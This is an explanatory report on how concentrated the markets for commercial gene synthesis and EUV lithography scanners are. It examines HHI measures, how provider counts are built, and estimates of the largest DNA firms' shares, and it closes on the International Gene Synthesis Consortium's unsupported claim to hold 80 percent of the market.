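# Market concentration in commercial gene synthesis and in EUV lithography tools

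## What are gene synthesis and EUV lithography, and how is market concentration measured?

Gene synthesis is the manufacture of gene-length DNA to a customer's specified sequence. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the patterns on computer chips using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the machine that does this is called an EUV scanner. Hundreds of companies sell synthetic DNA, while one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes every commercial EUV scanner. Economists describe this difference with measures of market concentration, which summarise how much of a market's sales a few firms hold.

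Gene synthesis turns a design on a computer into physical DNA, so people concerned with the misuse of biology see it as a point where a seller might prevent harm by refusing a dangerous order. EUV scanners interest people concerned with the misuse of AI because the most advanced AI chips depend on them. Comparing the two markets can help assess whether a few large DNA companies could shut out a buyer as the only maker of EUV scanners can.

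### Synthetic DNA and its sellers

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called nucleotides, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for a protein. In cells, two chains pair up, so the industry measures double-stranded DNA in base pairs and single strands in bases or nucleotides.

A customer designs a sequence on a computer and orders it from a provider, a company that sells custom synthetic DNA or its chemical relative, RNA. The provider makes the molecule and ships it as a laboratory reagent. Buyers include universities, public research bodies, company research teams and clinical laboratories, according to RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026).

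The standard chemistry for making DNA adds one nucleotide at a time, and errors accumulate as the strand grows. The Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two* puts the commercial limit at about 300 nucleotides, well short of a typical gene, although researchers reached 1,728 in a 2025 experiment. To make a gene, providers therefore usually join short strands into a longer piece. Ansa Biotechnologies, a US company, sells DNA of up to 50,000 nucleotides.

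Figures for the "DNA synthesis market" often combine different products. An oligonucleotide, or oligo, is a short single strand, usually up to about 200 bases long. Laboratories use oligos in diagnostic tests and for many other purposes. A gene fragment is a longer, double-stranded piece that arrives as loose DNA, and the customer does the remaining work. A finished gene arrives complete and checked, normally inside a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can copy. RAND Europe sorts orders only by length, into short oligos (31 to 50 base pairs), long oligos (51 to 200) and gene-length orders (over 200), so its gene-length class includes both fragments and finished genes.

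Some laboratories buy a benchtop synthesizer and make synthetic DNA in-house instead of ordering it from a provider. One model, from DNA Script, costs about $200,000. Laboratories that order DNA have to reorder when they use it up. The Centre for Future Generations reports prices of €0.10 to €0.30 per nucleotide, so a gene of 1,000 nucleotides costs between €100 and €300.

Synthesis screening, which a provider may do before making or shipping an order, has two parts. In sequence screening, the provider compares the order with reference databases and lists of regulated organisms and toxins, and staff review exact and near matches. In customer screening, the provider checks who the buyer is and where they work, consults lists of restricted parties, and considers whether the order fits a plausible scientific purpose and suitable facilities. RAND Europe notes that most orders clear the automated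 check without delay. For the rest, the provider may ask questions, change the order or, rarely, refuse it.

Much of this screening is voluntary. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, commits its members to a common screening protocol, though each member keeps its own database of flagged sequences. No law in the European Economic Area requires providers to screen. The European Commission proposed such a law in December 2025, and negotiations were continuing in early 2026.

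### What an EUV scanner does

Chipmakers build chips in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, the factory deposits a material, coats it with a light-sensitive film, prints a pattern on the film with light, and etches away what the pattern leaves exposed. Going from bare wafer to finished chips can take six months, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. The scanner prints the pattern by projecting light from a mask, which is the master copy of the pattern, and shrinking the image onto a small area of the wafer. It then shifts the wafer and prints again.

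How fine a line the scanner can print follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

Here CD is the smallest feature size, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus that light, and k₁ covers the other factors engineers can tune. Shorter wavelengths give smaller features. According to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, the EUV scanners now in volume production have an NA of 0.33 and print features of 13 nanometres, which implies a k₁ of about 0.32. The newest machines, known as High NA, have an NA of 0.55. For these, the formula with the same k₁ gives about 8 nanometres, which matches their stated resolution.

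The older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, uses longer wavelengths. Its best machines use 193-nanometre light and a numerical aperture of about 1.35, which at the same k₁ gives a resolution of about 46 nanometres. DUV scanners focus light through glass lenses, but glass is opaque at 13.5 nanometres, so EUV scanners must use mirrors instead of lenses, as IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* explains.

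Even on advanced chips, factories print only the most intricate layers with EUV and the rest with DUV, so a factory at the leading edge (the most advanced processes in volume production at a given date) needs both kinds of machine. Their capabilities overlap somewhat, because a chipmaker can get finer detail from DUV by exposing a single layer several times, a technique known as multiple patterning, though this takes more masks and process steps.

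A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. Its customers include "fabless" firms, which design and sell chips but own no factory. Integrated device manufacturers both design and make chips. AI systems run on leading-edge processors and large amounts of memory, and ASML states that makers of the most complex chips need EUV. A refusal to sell an EUV scanner therefore affects a foundry or another chipmaker first, and affects AI developers only through the chips that the factory then cannot make.

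Scanners are capital equipment, bought in small numbers and kept for years. ASML sold 535 systems in 2025, including measurement and inspection machines as well as EUV and DUV scanners, and booked revenue on just four High NA machines. About 95 percent of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. A DNA provider can refuse a buyer at each order, and the buyer can try another provider each time, while a toolmaker makes only a few, very large sales decisions. Refusing to sell also does not take away machines a buyer already has, though the buyer may still want the maker's parts and service.

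### Concentration ratios and the HHI

The simplest measure of concentration is the concentration ratio, the combined market share of the largest firms (four for CR4, five for CR5). It is easy to compute because it needs only a few shares, but it doesn't show how market share is divided among the largest firms or among the rest. For that reason, the OECD's *Executive Summary of the hearing on Market Concentration* (2019) prefers the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) wherever the data allow.

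The HHI is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Take a toy market of four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The top two hold 70 percent. The HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so markets with the same top-two share can score quite differently:

| Shares of the firms (percent) | Top-two share | HHI |
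|---|---|---|
| 35, 35, 10, 10, 10 | 70 | 2,750 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 70 | 3,000 |
| 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 70 | 4,000 |

The HHI ranges from near zero, with very many small firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly (100 squared). Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here 3.3. US competition agencies treat a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated, according to the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. These thresholds are conventions for judging mergers. The agencies raised them in 2010 and restored the older values in 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*.

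Calculating the HHI exactly requires every firm's share, which nobody has for a market with many small private companies. Squaring reduces the effect of this gap because it gives small shares little weight. Suppose an analyst knew only the two largest shares in the toy market, whose squares add up to 2,500. If a thousand tiny firms split the remaining 30 percent equally, they would add less than one point. If a single firm held all of it, that firm would add 900. The HHI must therefore be between 2,500 and 3,400, and the market is highly concentrated anywhere in that range.

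### Where to draw the market, and a share of what

A more serious difficulty is that both measures depend on how the market is defined. Snyder's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of Jeff Bezos telling the US Congress in 2020 that Amazon accounted for less than 1 percent of global retail, a figure that depends on treating all retail worldwide as one market. Defining a market too broadly can also hide monopolies. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Hearing on Methodologies to Measure Market Competition* (2022) points out that if ten products each have a single, different seller, and all ten are classified as one industry, the top three firms appear to hold just 30 percent.

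Competition agencies' standard method for defining a market is the hypothetical monopolist test. They ask whether a firm that was the only seller of a group of products in a region could profitably raise the price by a small but significant amount, often 5 percent. If it could, the group is a market. If too many customers would switch to something else, the group is too narrow. The US Department of Justice's *Market Definition* concedes that there may be many proper places to set a market's boundaries.

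For DNA, the analyst has to decide whether to count only finished genes, everything of gene length, or all synthetic DNA and RNA, including oligos, and whether to cover one region or the world. The choice is starker for lithography, where ASML has 100% of the market for EUV scanners but a smaller share of any market that also includes other makers' DUV machines.

The 5 percent test suits questions about price, so the market it defines can be right for judging a merger but too narrow for judging who could be shut out. A buyer whom every provider has turned away may accept substitutes that would be too slow or too expensive for a customer facing only a 5 percent price increase.

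Market share also depends on what is measured. Revenue is the usual choice because companies report it. The US Department of Justice's *Calculating Market Shares and Concentration* recommends unit sales where a cheap product can substitute for an expensive one, and capacity where a firm's importance lies in how fast it could expand output. The choice can reverse a ranking. If one provider fills 100 orders for finished genes at €300 each and another fills 900 orders for oligos at €10 each, the gene maker has 77 percent of the revenue but 10 percent of the orders. An investor would want the revenue figure. Someone asking how many orders pass through a screening system would want the order count, and someone asking whether smaller firms could serve a rejected customer would want those firms' spare capacity.

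### Share and control

Denying a particular buyer an input requires control, the ability to keep that buyer from getting it from any seller. No measure of concentration captures control directly. The OECD warns against confusing concentration with market power, which is the ability to make customers accept worse terms. Fierce competition may leave only a few efficient firms, and a seller in a fragmented market may have captive customers. Control requires more than market power, because the buyer can still get the input if even one seller is willing to supply it.

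If the two largest firms in the earlier toy market, which together hold 70 percent, refuse a buyer, the buyer can turn to the two smaller firms, called the competitive fringe. The fringe can probably supply a buyer who wants a hundredth of the market's output, but it would have to expand to supply one who wants half. Unless it expands, the two large firms are together pivotal, meaning that the buyer cannot meet that demand without them. A monopolist is pivotal for orders of any size, whereas the two firms' 70 percent share gives them a great deal of control over a very large customer and almost none over a small one.

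In competition law, the US Department of Justice explains, sellers can impose worse terms on a chosen group of customers only if they can treat those customers differently and the customers can't avoid the terms by buying through somebody else. Refusing to sell is the extreme case of worse terms, so the seller must be able to recognise the buyers it means to refuse, and resale must be difficult. Even a monopolist has incomplete control over who gets its product if buyers can easily resell it.

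Policy writers also use the word more loosely. RAND Europe calls synthesis screening a "critical point of control", meaning a stage in the process where a check can be useful. It also expects that, while screening stays optional, some customers will take their orders to providers with weaker safeguards. A stage can be a sensible place for a check even if no company there controls who gets through. Control can also belong to a state. ASML needs an export licence from the Dutch government to ship its immersion DUV systems, the most advanced DUV machines, outside the European Union, so the government makes the final decision on those sales.

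## How many companies make synthetic DNA, and where are they?

The number of companies that make synthetic DNA matters because a buyer can be shut out only if every company able to supply it refuses. Published worldwide counts range from about 65 to 1,023, mostly because they cover different kinds of business. The highest totals include resellers and makers of benchtop machines as well as companies that synthesise DNA, while the lowest seems to leave out most firms that make only oligos (short DNA strands). No published count covers only the companies that make gene-length DNA themselves, but a reasonable estimate is 60 to 150.

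### The longest list

The Global DNA Synthesis Map is a public database from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva foundation that promotes screening. Publications that draw on it give different totals. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) refers to more than 700 known providers. A RAND Europe study, also led by Zakaria, reports 1,000 companies in 81 countries. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2026), a staff paper supporting the proposed EU law, gives a total of 1,023.

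All three appeared between March and June 2026. Zakaria and colleagues published last but cite a 2025 version of the map, whereas RAND Europe cites a 2026 version, so the list probably grew between the two versions. It is more likely that IBBIS found existing firms or widened its definition of a provider than that some 300 DNA companies opened in so short a time. Both publications also give 69 as the number of companies known to screen their orders. If that number was up to date both times, IBBIS had not established whether the added companies screen orders, as one would expect with small or local firms.

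### What kinds of company the list contains

The clearest view of the list's make-up comes from Europe. IBBIS places 215 of the 1,023 companies in the EU, and the European Commission sorts about half of them by type:

| Type of company in the EU | Number |
|---|---|
| Custom synthesis, including oligos and DNA for data storage | 66 |
| Third-party vendors (resellers) | 40 |
| Makers of benchtop synthesizers | 4 |
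| Other companies, type not given | 105 |
| Total | 215 |

Fewer than a third of the EU entries make DNA to order, and some of those make only oligos or use DNA to store digital files. The 105 companies without a type may sell standard products from stock or supply materials to DNA makers. The proposed law deals with custom-made sequences, so it would not need to cover such firms.

Counting resellers as suppliers overstates the number of independent sources, because resellers sell DNA that other companies make. Forty resellers that all bought from the same three manufacturers would add no independent sources. They would still matter for screening, because each sells to customers with whom the manufacturer may have no contact.

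The European Commission blurs these categories when it says that around 100 EU companies fall within the law's scope and make up about 20 percent of the world's DNA synthesis companies. The 20 percent is 215 divided by 1,023, but the 110 companies in scope (custom makers, resellers and machine makers together) are only about 11 percent. The staff paper also assumes that custom synthesis brings in half of the EU's DNA synthesis revenue, because 110 is about half of 215, and on that basis estimates a market of roughly €500 million.

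That step works only if the companies in scope are, on average, as large as the rest, because a count gives every company the same weight. DNA companies vary widely in size. Kane and Parker (2024), in *Screening State of Play*, approached 56 providers and other organisations in the field about their screening practices. Those that responded ranged from laboratories with fewer than ten people to multinationals with more than 50 international locations and billions of dollars in annual revenue.

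For the EU, RAND Europe estimates that between 100 and 300 companies supply synthetic DNA or RNA, benchtop machines or both, a range that includes the 215. But RAND also finds about 150 companies producing custom DNA or RNA, more than twice the Commission's 66, even though both numbers are based on IBBIS data. RAND may have counted some resellers as producers, or IBBIS may have reclassified companies between March and May. The Commission's 66 is the safer number for manufacturing because the Commission lists resellers and machine makers separately.

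### How many make gene-length DNA?

*DNA Synthesis Technologies and Services Market*, by the market-research firm Roots Analysis, gives the lowest worldwide count, around 65 companies that claim expertise in DNA synthesis. More than half of them are small and recently founded. The report covers oligo manufacturers in two separate case studies, one on research and diagnostics and one on therapeutics, which probably explains much of why its count is lower than IBBIS's.

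However, the count of 65 includes more than gene makers. Roots Analysis profiles GenScript and Eurofins Genomics, which sell synthetic DNA, but also DNA Script, whose benchtop machine makes oligos. The count may also be old, since Roots Analysis's figures on partnerships between companies stop at 2021, though its forecasts run to 2035. The field has many young, small firms, so a list from around 2021 would miss a good number of today's sellers.

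Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which researchers ordered DNA fragments from 38 providers, and 36 shipped them. At least 36 companies therefore sell such fragments, although some may not have made their own. The total may be higher because the researchers had no need to try every seller in the world.

National totals help set an upper limit. According to *India's DNA synthesis landscape*, the United States has 111 companies offering custom synthesis, China 77 and India 31. Adding the EU's 66 gives 285, before counting Britain, Japan, South Korea, Brazil or anywhere else. If the whole IBBIS list has the same mix as its European part, 31 percent of the 1,023 companies, or about 314, make DNA or RNA to order. That would leave only about 29 outside the EU and those three countries, which seems too few, so the true total is probably somewhat higher. Between 300 and 400 is a fair guess.

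Only some of those 300 to 400 companies join oligos into genes; the rest make only oligos. If there are 350 custom makers and one in five makes genes, there would be 70 gene makers, which is close to the Roots figure. If two in five do, there would be 140. The estimate of 60 to 150 is based on this range.

This estimate is uncertain because the share is a guess and no public source reports it. The outer limits are firmer. A number under 40 would be surprising given the fragment orders and the older count below, as would one over 300 given how many custom makers must sell only oligos. Someone could settle the matter by recording the longest product that each company on the IBBIS list makes in its own facilities.

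### "Dozens of companies"

Writers often say that "dozens of companies" sell synthetic DNA. Whether they are right depends on the product:

| Companies worldwide | What the count covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1,023 | Makers of any length, resellers, machine makers and others | European Commission, from IBBIS data |
| More than 700 | Known providers on an earlier version of the same list | Zakaria and colleagues |
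| 300 to 400 | Makers of custom DNA or RNA of any length | Estimate from national and EU totals |
| 60 to 150 | Makers of gene-length DNA | Estimate |
| About 65 | DNA synthesis firms, with oligo makers treated separately | Roots Analysis |

The phrase is about right for gene-length DNA, though perhaps a little low. It is too low for custom DNA in general, since the United States alone has more than a hundred sellers, and it is far off as a description of everyone on the IBBIS list.

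The phrase may also date from an earlier period. In an article on the founding of the IGSC in 2009, the trade magazine GEN put the number of gene-synthesis companies worldwide at between 40 and 50. The comparable figure today is 60 to 150, so the number may have grown by a third or tripled, and both estimates are too imprecise to determine which. Comparing GEN's figure with 1,023 would wrongly suggest more than twentyfold growth, because GEN counted only gene-synthesis companies.

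Net totals like these also don't show turnover. If 20 companies had closed or merged since 2009 and 50 had opened, the total would have risen by only 30, though most of the sellers would be new. The Roots count includes many recently founded firms, which suggests that new companies keep entering the market.

### Where the companies are

No country has a majority of the custom makers. The United States has the most, with 111, or about a third of the estimated world total. China is second with 77 and India third with 31. The EU has 66 in total, but no member state has more than India. IBBIS's *Scaling adoption of synthesis screening outside the US and EU* gives the same ranking for China and India.

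If all 177 custom makers in the United States and the EU turned away the same buyer, at least 108 companies would remain in China and India alone. Some of those make only oligos, and some might also refuse. Still, an agreement limited to U.S. and EU companies would leave out a large part of the world's sellers.

National totals also depend on whether companies are counted by headquarters or by production site. Asimov Press' *Making DNA* reports that Integrated DNA Technologies, based in Iowa, makes its sequences only at US facilities. Randall Hughes, who runs the US Army's Biofoundry in Texas, told the magazine that other companies say the same but that some have moved production to China. Kane and Parker classed a multinational respondent as international if its gene synthesis took place outside the United States, even when its global headquarters were American.

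DNA is light and providers ship it abroad, so the number of local companies doesn't show how many sellers a buyer can choose from. IBBIS mentions one large Chinese provider with customers in over 100 countries, and describes medium-to-large companies in China, India, South Korea and Brazil that sell to the United States and the EU. For a laboratory in a small country with no DNA maker, the number of foreign companies that will deliver there matters more, but no published map shows it. The EU's proposed law would also cover foreign companies that sell custom DNA or RNA to EU customers.

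Some regions rely more on imports and distributors. Labmate Online's *New partnerships expand access to on-demand DNA synthesis* (March 2026) reported that DNA Script had signed up distributors for its benchtop machine in Latin America, Japan and South Korea. The company presented the machine as an alternative to overseas suppliers for laboratories far from the manufacturing hubs of Europe and the United States. This is a sales announcement and doesn't show that those markets lack their own producers. South Korea and Brazil both have companies that IBBIS wants to persuade to screen. Through distributors, a single manufacturer can also appear in several countries under different sellers' names.

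Africa appears to have fewer suppliers. IBBIS describes one leading provider that serves customers across southern, eastern, western and central Africa. The number of other providers is harder to establish. Zakaria and colleagues draw on interviews that IBBIS conducted in 15 African countries, but they do not claim complete coverage of poorer regions.

The totals for Africa, the Middle East and parts of Latin America are therefore the most likely to be too low. Small firms are hard to study anywhere. Of the 56 organisations that Kane and Parker contacted, only 18 gave an interview or written answers, and 14 of those belonged to the IGSC. Researchers could easily miss a company with a handful of staff, a website in the local language and no link to an international association, even if nearby laboratories had no trouble finding it.

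## What share of sales do the largest DNA synthesis companies hold?

The five largest companies probably account for between 45 and 75 percent of world gene synthesis sales, and no single company appears to have much more than a quarter. The range is wide because estimates of the total market differ more than sixfold and most of the large companies don't publish their gene synthesis revenue.

### The estimate of 45 to 50 percent

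Five companies together take roughly 45 to 50 percent of world gene synthesis revenue, according to RAND Europe, which attributes the estimate to a 2024 blog post by Heena Singh of the market-research firm BCC Research. The five are GenScript, Thermo Fisher (a large laboratory supplier), Twist Bioscience (a Californian company that makes DNA on silicon chips), Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT) and Eurofins (a testing group). All of them belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which has long claimed that its members together hold about 80 percent of the market.

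BCC Research's post *Top 5 Companies in the Gene Synthesis Market* (2024) does not support the claim. It describes five companies as dominating the market, but its text gives no share for them, separately or together. It also lists a different five, with Merck and Azenta in place of Twist and IDT. Singh works in email marketing at BCC Research, and the post promotes the firm's research. The sales description for the firm's paid report on the same market, *Gene Synthesis*, advertises company market shares, but the report's list of tables shows only a ranking of companies for 2022.

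The figure more likely comes from Global Market Insights' *Gene Synthesis Market* (2025), which lists the same five companies as RAND in the same order and puts their combined share of the world market at 47.1 percent. That report appeared in November, four months before RAND's study. RAND probably cited the wrong source, although nothing in its study confirms this.

The number may be right despite the wrong reference, but it depends on an estimate of market size that changed greatly between editions of the same report. In an earlier edition, *Gene Synthesis Market Share*, Faizullabhoy and Wani (2023) estimated the world market at $2.1 billion in 2022. Their 2025 edition gives $472 million for 2021 and $766 million for 2023, which implies roughly $600 million for 2022. A company's share of the 2022 market would therefore be more than three times as large under the later edition, given the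 same sales.

A rival firm gives a much higher figure. According to QYResearch's *Global Gene Synthesis Market Research Report 2024* (2024), the top five companies took 72.41 percent of revenue in 2023. *Global Gene Synthesis Service Market Growth Status and Outlook 2024-2030* also has about 72 percent, but the match is so close that the two probably share a source. The gap between 47 and 72 percent looks like a disagreement about the large companies. Converting the percentages into dollars shows otherwise:

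| Estimate | Five largest | All other companies | World market |
|---|---|---|---|
| QYResearch, 2023 | $417 million | $159 million | $576 million |
| Global Market Insights, 2024 | $448 million | $504 million | $952 million |

QYResearch and Global Market Insights give nearly the same combined sales for the five largest companies, although QYResearch doesn't name them. Their estimates for the remaining companies differ, and a year's growth explains only a little of the difference. If about 100 companies make genes, the smaller ones would average $1.7 million a year in sales on QYResearch's figures and $5.3 million on Global Market Insights' figures. Either average is plausible for small private companies that don't publish accounts, so the leaders' share is uncertain mostly because the smaller companies' sales are uncertain.

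### Bulk and specialised DNA

A single share for the whole market may also hide differences between the markets for bulk and specialised DNA. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, write that about four companies (IDT, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher) control a significant portion of bulk DNA synthesis. Dozens of smaller companies focus on specialised products, such as long or structurally complex sequences. Large-scale manufacturing gives the leaders a cost advantage in bulk work. Specialised DNA is harder to make, and small companies compete in that market on technical capability.

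Hovde and colleagues work at two US policy organisations, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the American Enterprise Institute, and interviewed DNA companies and scientists who buy from them. They give no percentage, and "a significant portion" could mean a third or four fifths. They also had a reason to stress competition, since they were responding to the concern that compulsory screening would entrench the largest companies. Still, the division they describe is plausible and fits the other figures.

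Global Market Insights estimates that standard genes made up 67.6 percent of 2024 sales, about $643 million, and complex genes the remaining $308 million. If the five leaders earned all their $448 million from standard genes, they would hold 70 percent of that business and none of the complex work. If they sold both kinds in proportion to the market, they would hold 47 percent of each. Their actual mix is probably between these two cases, which would give them more than 47 percent of standard gene sales and less than 47 percent of complex gene sales.

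### GenScript's prospectus

The best-documented share is from 2014, when GenScript sold $35 million of genes, or 25.6 percent of a $137 million world market. GenScript claimed this made it the largest seller. The world market for oligos was $241 million that year. These figures come from GenScript's IPO prospectus, which used a market survey it commissioned from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan. The biotechnology analyst Rob Carlson reported them in *On DNA and Transistors*.

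The $35 million sales figure is more reliable than the $137 million market figure, because a company knows its own sales and investors rely on its prospectus. The $137 million is a consultant's estimate, and it surprised Carlson. He had estimated the gene market at about $350 million and the oligo market at about $700 million, based on price lists, publications and conversations in the industry. Using his gene market estimate, GenScript's share would have been 10 percent.

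Global Market Insights still ranks GenScript first in 2024, with 14.6 percent. The two estimates imply that GenScript's gene sales quadrupled in ten years, to about $139 million, while its share fell by more than 40 percent. Twist's growth could explain much of that fall, but so could a change in how analysts defined the market. The published figures aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

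### A sixfold spread in market size

The denominator has become no clearer since 2014. For 2026, the lowest estimate comes from DIResearch's *Global Gene Synthesis Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report 2026* (2026) and the highest from 360iResearch's *Gene Synthesis Market by Product, Technology, Application, End-User*. Two figures from the middle of the range come from Mordor Intelligence's *Gene Synthesis* and from a separate listing, 360iResearch's *Gene Synthesis Market*. The last column shows what each would mean for a company with $300 million in sales:

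| Estimate | World market in 2026 | Share of a company selling $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| DIResearch | $0.88 billion | 34% |
| Global Market Insights, projected from its 2025 figure | $1.3 billion | 23% |
| Mordor Intelligence | $2.85 billion | 11% |
| 360iResearch, lower listing | $3.02 billion | 10% |
| 360iResearch, higher listing | $5.76 billion | 5% |

Differences in scope explain much of this. 360iResearch includes instruments, enzymes, kits and oligos as well as gene synthesis services. Mordor Intelligence also counts oligos, which make up 54.82 percent of its 2025 total. Without them, about $1.1 billion remains for assembling genes, the same as the Global Market Insights estimate for 2025. The match may be partly coincidence, because Mordor divides the market by production method and providers build genes from oligos.

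Differences in scope don't fully explain why the totals vary. Both 360iResearch listings cover instruments, reagents and services and carry the same product code, but one total is nearly twice the other. The method statement for the lower one describes a focus on qualitative evidence "rather than market sizing, market share, or forecasting", even though the page opens with a market size.

The 2014 figure gives a rough check on which totals could describe genes alone. Starting from $137 million, the market would have had to grow by about 17 percent a year for twelve years to reach DIResearch's $882 million. To reach $5.76 billion, it would have had to grow by 37 percent a year, or 26 percent from Carlson's higher starting point. Frost & Sullivan had forecast 14.7 percent a year for 2015 to 2019, and Carlson doubted the market would grow even that fast. For genes alone, a total of around $1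 billion is therefore much more plausible than several billion, and the hypothetical company's share would be nearer 30 percent than 5.

The low estimate also has a weakness, because DIResearch leaves Twist off its list of major suppliers even though Twist expects more than $450 million in revenue for its 2026 fiscal year. The list may be out of date, since it closely resembles the one in *Global Gene Synthesis Service Market Growth Status and Outlook*, down to the misspelling "Thermofischer".

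### What the companies disclose

Company accounts should be a better starting point because they record actual sales, and they work fairly well for Twist. Its revenue was $376.6 million in fiscal 2025, which ended that September, according to the Associated Press' *Twist Bioscience* (2025). Pulse 2.0's *Twist Bioscience* reported after the third quarter that the company forecast $456 million to $457 million for fiscal 2026.

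Only about half of that comes from making DNA to order. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, Twist Bioscience earned $52.6 million from products used to sequence, or read, DNA and $51.1 million from what it calls DNA Synthesis and Protein Solutions. If the same split held all year, the DNA and protein business would bring in about $225 million, which is still too high for genes because it includes proteins. A narrower category, synthetic biology, earned $39.5 million in the last quarter of fiscal 2025, or about $158 million at an annual rate, according to Intrinsic Alpha's *Twist Bioscience Corporation*.

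Twist probably sells between $150 million and $225 million of gene-related products a year, which is 12 to 26 percent of a market worth $0.88 billion to $1.3 billion. Using the company's total revenue instead would overstate its share at 35 to 52 percent.

These accounts also cast some doubt on the ranking from Global Market Insights. Twist's DNA and protein business earned $40.1 million in the last three months of 2024, an annual rate of $160 million. That exceeds the $139 million implied for GenScript, which the ranking puts first. Either a fair part of Twist's $160 million did not come from gene synthesis, or Twist had already overtaken GenScript.

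The other large sellers offer much less to work with:

- GenScript gave its gene sales separately in the prospectus. In its regular accounts, gene synthesis is part of a broader life-science business. BCC Research counted four business segments at the company in 2024.
- IDT belongs to Danaher, a far larger group, and sells oligos as well as genes. Danaher's total revenue is no guide to either.
- Eurofins earns most of its money from testing. Its subsidiary Eurofins Genomics also sells sequencing and genetic tests, so even that subsidiary's revenue would overstate its gene sales.
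- Azenta has two segments, by BCC Research's count. Its gene synthesis brand, GENEWIZ, sells sequencing too.
- Thermo Fisher has four segments, each covering far more than synthetic DNA.

These companies' published revenues would therefore add up to many times the size of the gene synthesis market. Analysts who publish a top-five share must be estimating how much of most companies' sales comes from gene synthesis, whether from interviews, price lists or guesswork. QYResearch sells a table of gene synthesis revenue by company in a $2,900 report, but buyers would still have to trust its estimates.

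Twist shipped about 938,000 genes in 2025, according to Particle.news' *Twist Bioscience Lifts 2026 Sales Outlook, Targets Q4 EBITDA Breakeven*. Carlson's rough estimate for the entire world in 2014 was a million. Twist's gene shipments rose by 56 percent in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, while its DNA and protein revenue had grown by 27 percent in the first quarter, so its average revenue per gene is probably falling. If Twist charges less than its rivals, its share of the genes made worldwide is larger than its share of gene revenue.

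### Oligos and genes

The top-five figures above apply only to gene synthesis, not to synthetic DNA as a whole. In 2014, oligos accounted for 64 percent of the $378 million in combined oligo and gene synthesis sales. GenScript's gene sales were a quarter of the gene synthesis market but only 9 percent of the combined market, not counting any oligo sales.

Oligos exceed genes by a wider margin in quantity than in sales. Carlson divided the market totals by GenScript's average prices and got about 4.8 billion bases of oligos and roughly 1 billion bases of genes. A company could therefore make most of the world's synthetic DNA by length while making few genes.

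This matters most for IDT, which is best known for oligos. It is one of the four bulk producers that Hovde and colleagues name and one of the five gene companies in the Global Market Insights estimate, but its rank in oligos could differ greatly from its rank in genes. The gene figures are needed to judge who could supply a finished gene, while oligo figures matter for a buyer who can assemble the gene.

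### Does the United States hold 55 percent?

Hovde and colleagues also write that the United States has 55 percent of the world market. They link to a page by Fortune Business Insights, another market-research firm, which gives a 54.61 percent share for North America. That figure includes at least one other country and covers all DNA synthesis. An anonymous summary, *DNA Synthesis Market Forecast Opportunities in Drug Discovery and Personalized Medicine*, gives 55.04 percent for North America in 2024, apparently from a later edition of the same research.

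For gene synthesis alone, the published shares are lower:

| Estimate | North America | Asia-Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Mordor Intelligence, 2025 | 42% | not given |
| Global Market Insights, 2024 | 40% | not given |
| *Global Gene Synthesis Service Market Growth Status and Outlook 2024-2030* | nearly 36% | 33% |
| QYResearch, 2023 | 34% | 36% |

Global Market Insights also gives a figure of $359 million for the United States, 38 percent of its world total. QYResearch places Asia-Pacific slightly ahead of North America.

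These percentages probably reflect where customers are. *Global Gene Synthesis Service Market Growth Status and Outlook* calls its figures shares of consumption. The other firms don't define theirs, but Mordor Intelligence attributes North America's lead to its venture capital, drug companies and regulation, which are mostly reasons for laboratories there to buy more DNA. Measured by consumption, a gene made in China for a laboratory in Boston counts as North American revenue. Researchers told Hovde and colleagues that US biotechnology is increasingly sending its low-cost bulk orders to China. These orders would keep the North American share up while production moved abroad.

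American companies may nonetheless make a large part of the world's genes. Of the five companies that Global Market Insights credits with 47.1 percent of sales, only Eurofins is clearly European. Its share can't exceed the leader's 14.6 percent, so the other four must together hold at least 32.5 percent. This estimate counts GenScript as American, following BCC Research, which describes it as based in New Jersey, and ignores where each company's factories are.

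A US law on what American laboratories may buy would also bind foreign companies that want to sell to them, so its reach would depend on the US share of customers. The reach of a law on what American factories may make would depend on the US share of production, which none of these estimates provides.

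## Does one industry consortium cover 80 percent of gene synthesis?

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) probably sell more than half of the world's synthetic genes, but nobody has shown that they sell 80 percent. Five companies first claimed that share in 2009, without publishing any data. The figure may be roughly right for genes, but it is almost certainly wrong for synthetic DNA as a whole. It is also a poor basis for the common statement that 20 percent of orders go unscreened.

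### The claim of 2009

In November 2009, Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT) founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed to screen orders and customers under a common protocol. In their announcement, *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, they said that together they had about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The announcement includes no method, source or figures for the individual companies, and it doesn't define capacity. The word normally means how much a company could make, which may be well above what it sells.

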